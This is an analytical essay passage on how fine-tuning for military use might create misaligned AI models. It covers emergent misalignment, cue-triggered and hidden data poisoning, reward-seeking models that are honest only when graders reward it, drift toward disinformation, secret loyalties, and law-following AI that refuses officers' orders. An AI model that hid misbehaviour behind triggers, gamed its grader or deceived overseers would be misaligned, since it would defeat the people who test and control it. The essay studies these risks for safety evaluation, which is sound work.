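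One of the two main explanations, from Wang and colleagues, is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including villains, and that training on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate a villain. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the normal model misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the misbehaviour.

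In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this. They measured how similar a model's internal representation of each test question was to its representation of the training data. The less similar the question, the less harmful the answer, with an average correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect relationship). Models that were simply told to act evil showed no such pattern. When they rewrote the same bad examples in another format, such as by turning medical advice into computer code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Both accounts may be partly right, if questions that resemble the training data trigger the villain's voice more easily.

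### Would lawful military training do the same?

Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry that tunes a model to refuse less could inadvertently get one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. They didn't test this. The closest available test is of OpenAI's helpful-only model, which had real but narrow faults.

Ordinary military data also differs from the data in these experiments, where the insecure code and the wrong advice harmed the person who had asked for help. A correct answer about how much explosive will bring down a bridge has a violent use, but it gives the engineer what he asked for. The controls suggest that whether the answer serves the person asking matters more than whether the subject is dangerous, since a model could learn to write flawed code for a student who wanted it without turning malicious.

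*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) weakened that last piece of evidence. GPT-4.1, trained on the educational version of the data, behaved well on the usual questions but gave misaligned answers when told that the task was for educational purposes. A model trained on lawful strike plans might likewise behave well in a general safety test and misbehave when a request looked like a military order. It might equally behave well in both cases, and no published experiment seems to have tested this.

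Dubiński and colleagues also found that harmless data can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions. But a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked to put its answers in a code template, and some misalignment remained at just 5%. In another test, they trained a model on recipes and hid poisonous ingredients only in the fish recipes. The model answered a bored driver normally but sometimes gave a misaligned answer to somebody bored on a fishing trip.

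This should worry a military buyer more than the original experiment does. If the bad examples in a military dataset concern air strikes, the model is most likely to misbehave on questions about air strikes. Those questions are also the hardest for outside evaluators to see and the most dangerous to get wrong. Large military datasets will contain mistakes, because other models write many of the examples. Wang and colleagues needed wrong answers in about a quarter of their health data to cause mild misalignment, and a competent supplier should have a much lower error rate. But the Wang team's tests did not include the kind of cues that Dubiński's team used.

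A careful supplier can reduce the risk. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill after 8 of 40 training steps and was still as well aligned as its control. Wang and colleagues reversed almost all the measured misalignment in GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński's team tried a similar repair with up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, but the models still misbehaved when prompts resembled the original data. Stopping early therefore looks safer than repairing the model afterwards, though a supplier can only tell when to stop if it knows what to test for.

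### Goals that nobody chose

A military model could also acquire a distant goal gradually, without anyone asking for it. Suppose that half of a planning model's proposals overstate their chances of success, and that busy officers approve 60% of those but only 40% of the cautious ones. If the developer trains the next version only on the approved plans, and it copies their mix of styles, 60% of its plans will be overstated. If the same process repeats, the share will rise to 69% and then 77%, even though nobody rewarded exaggeration as such.

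*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows the same process in a simulation of reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on the quality of the learner's actions, but a trait that tended to accompany good actions spread, and one that tended to accompany poor actions declined.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried something similar with language models. They had two small models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for an audience of 20 simulated people, then trained them on the versions the audience preferred. They told the models to stay truthful, but misleading or harmful content increased in nine out of ten comparisons. Disinformation in one model's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from only 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. The other model's posts became more accurate. The drift was modest, but it followed a single short round of training, and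 a military developer might run many.

Larger models may learn to pursue the reward itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader (the software that scores answers) rewarded a certain coding style and the developer or user wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The measure was

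grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does

A model that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero. The gap in the grader's favour grew during training. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the job. Whether a version from late in training kept its promise depended strongly on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Commercial models get safety training afterwards, which may change this.

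A military model like that might be honest only in exercises where it expected inspectors to reward honesty. *Physics of RL*, an essay built on a simple mathematical model, suggests that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, because a habit of working out what the grader rewards helps in every training environment. A general-purpose military model would need very varied training.

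Pressure for speed makes such drift harder to catch. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth calls for measures of how fast offices deploy AI and says that obstacles in testing and evaluation now count as operational risks. According to the copy of the Department of War (2026) memo, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires its priority projects to demonstrate progress every month. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the memo's line that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" there could mean agreement among offices rather than the goals of an AI, but the line supports less checking in either case.

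These targets apply to officials and aren't part of any model's reward, but they can still influence which models a ministry keeps. If a ministry tries new models every month and keeps the ones that impress commanders in a short demonstration, confident models will tend to survive, much as confident plans did in the example above. A ministry seems more likely to end up with a model that has an unwanted goal this way than by deliberate decision, because nobody has to want the result and it can happen even if the ministry asked for obedience.

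### Giving the law the last word

One proposal is a law-following AI, which O'Keefe defined in *Law-Following AI 1* as an AI that rigorously obeys a defined set of human laws, as if they applied to it as they do to a person, whether or not its user wants it to. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, develop the idea for AI agents that can do computer work as well as human experts. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, apply it to government and argue that before a state gives an agent any of its power, somebody should verify that the agent will obey the law even when ordered not to.

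A model that follows lawful orders and refuses unlawful ones would appeal to armed forces because it would plan a lawful strike on a bridge but decline to attack a working hospital. It would also restore some of the protection against coups that would be lost if AI replaced human soldiers, because it would refuse a president's order to arrest the legislature. Lawfulness is a better standard for a military model than a commercial company's idea of harm, which can rule out much of what an army legitimately does.

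The obvious objection is that a machine could then overrule an officer. Suppose officers give a model 10,000 orders, ten of them plainly unlawful, and it judges 99% of each kind correctly. It would block nearly all of the ten, but also about 100 lawful orders, some in the middle of a battle. An enemy who understood the model could make this worse by painting hospital markings on an ammunition store. The officer may also know something the model doesn't, such as that everyone left the target building yesterday.

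Supporters can answer that the law already expects human soldiers to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and armies still function. The model could also pass a doubtful order to a second officer or a military lawyer and leave the decision to them. That would take some time but greatly reduce the damage from wrong refusals. It would work badly on the submarine's 90-day patrol, when the model would have nobody to ask.

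It is also unclear whose reading of the law the model should follow. Modern Diplomacy objects that a rule against unlawful uses is no safeguard if the executive decides what is lawful. A government that can rewrite the model's legal guidance can turn a law-following model back into an obedient one. Even a correct reading of the law wouldn't help if the model's information were wrong. A law-following model given only the outdated records on the school in Minab would have classified the building as part of a military base.

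The proposal also raises more technical difficulties. It would give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether that idea has a sound legal basis and whether developers could build such agents. The findings of Højmark and colleagues give one reason for doubt, since a model might obey the law only while it believed its grader was checking. A military version would also need the legal position of a soldier, who may lawfully kill enemy combatants, because a model that applied the law for civilians would refuse most of the work. Intelligence agencies routinely break the laws of other countries, so somebody would have to choose which laws bind their models.

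### What would tell these views apart?

| View | What contracts would show | What tests would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministries want distant goals | Rewards for outcomes, whatever a user asked for | A model keeps its aim when an officer changes the order |
| Ministries want obedience | Rewards for carrying out requests, including orders to stop | A model gives up a winning position when told to |
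| Goals drift by themselves | Nothing unusual | Later versions behave worse when they expect nobody to check |

Contracts are the most direct evidence, and the redacted section on Mission Models in OpenAI's contract could answer much of the question if it gives the scoring rules. The new version of the autonomous weapons directive may be easier to read, and a requirement to test whether systems obey a recall would be some evidence that the military wants obedient systems. It also matters how agencies use the planned test range for national security AI. The range is a safeguard if they only examine finished models on it, but if they use wins there as rewards for further training, they will have built what they need to train a model for a non-assistant objective.

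Drift wouldn't show up in a contract, so somebody would have to compare successive versions of a model. Højmark's method would suit this. An evaluator with security clearance could teach two copies opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards victory or restraint, and see whose wishes each copy follows. A secret loyalty would be harder to find, because its makers would train the model to pass such tests. The evaluators would also need to be outside the suspected plotters' command.

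A fairly small experiment could resolve the doubt about lawful military data. A laboratory could fine-tune one copy of a large model on correct answers to military questions and another on correct answers about a subject such as civil engineering. It could then ask both copies the same questions, unrelated to either subject, first plainly and then formatted as orders. If the military copy did worse only on the orders, an ordinary safety test would miss the problem.
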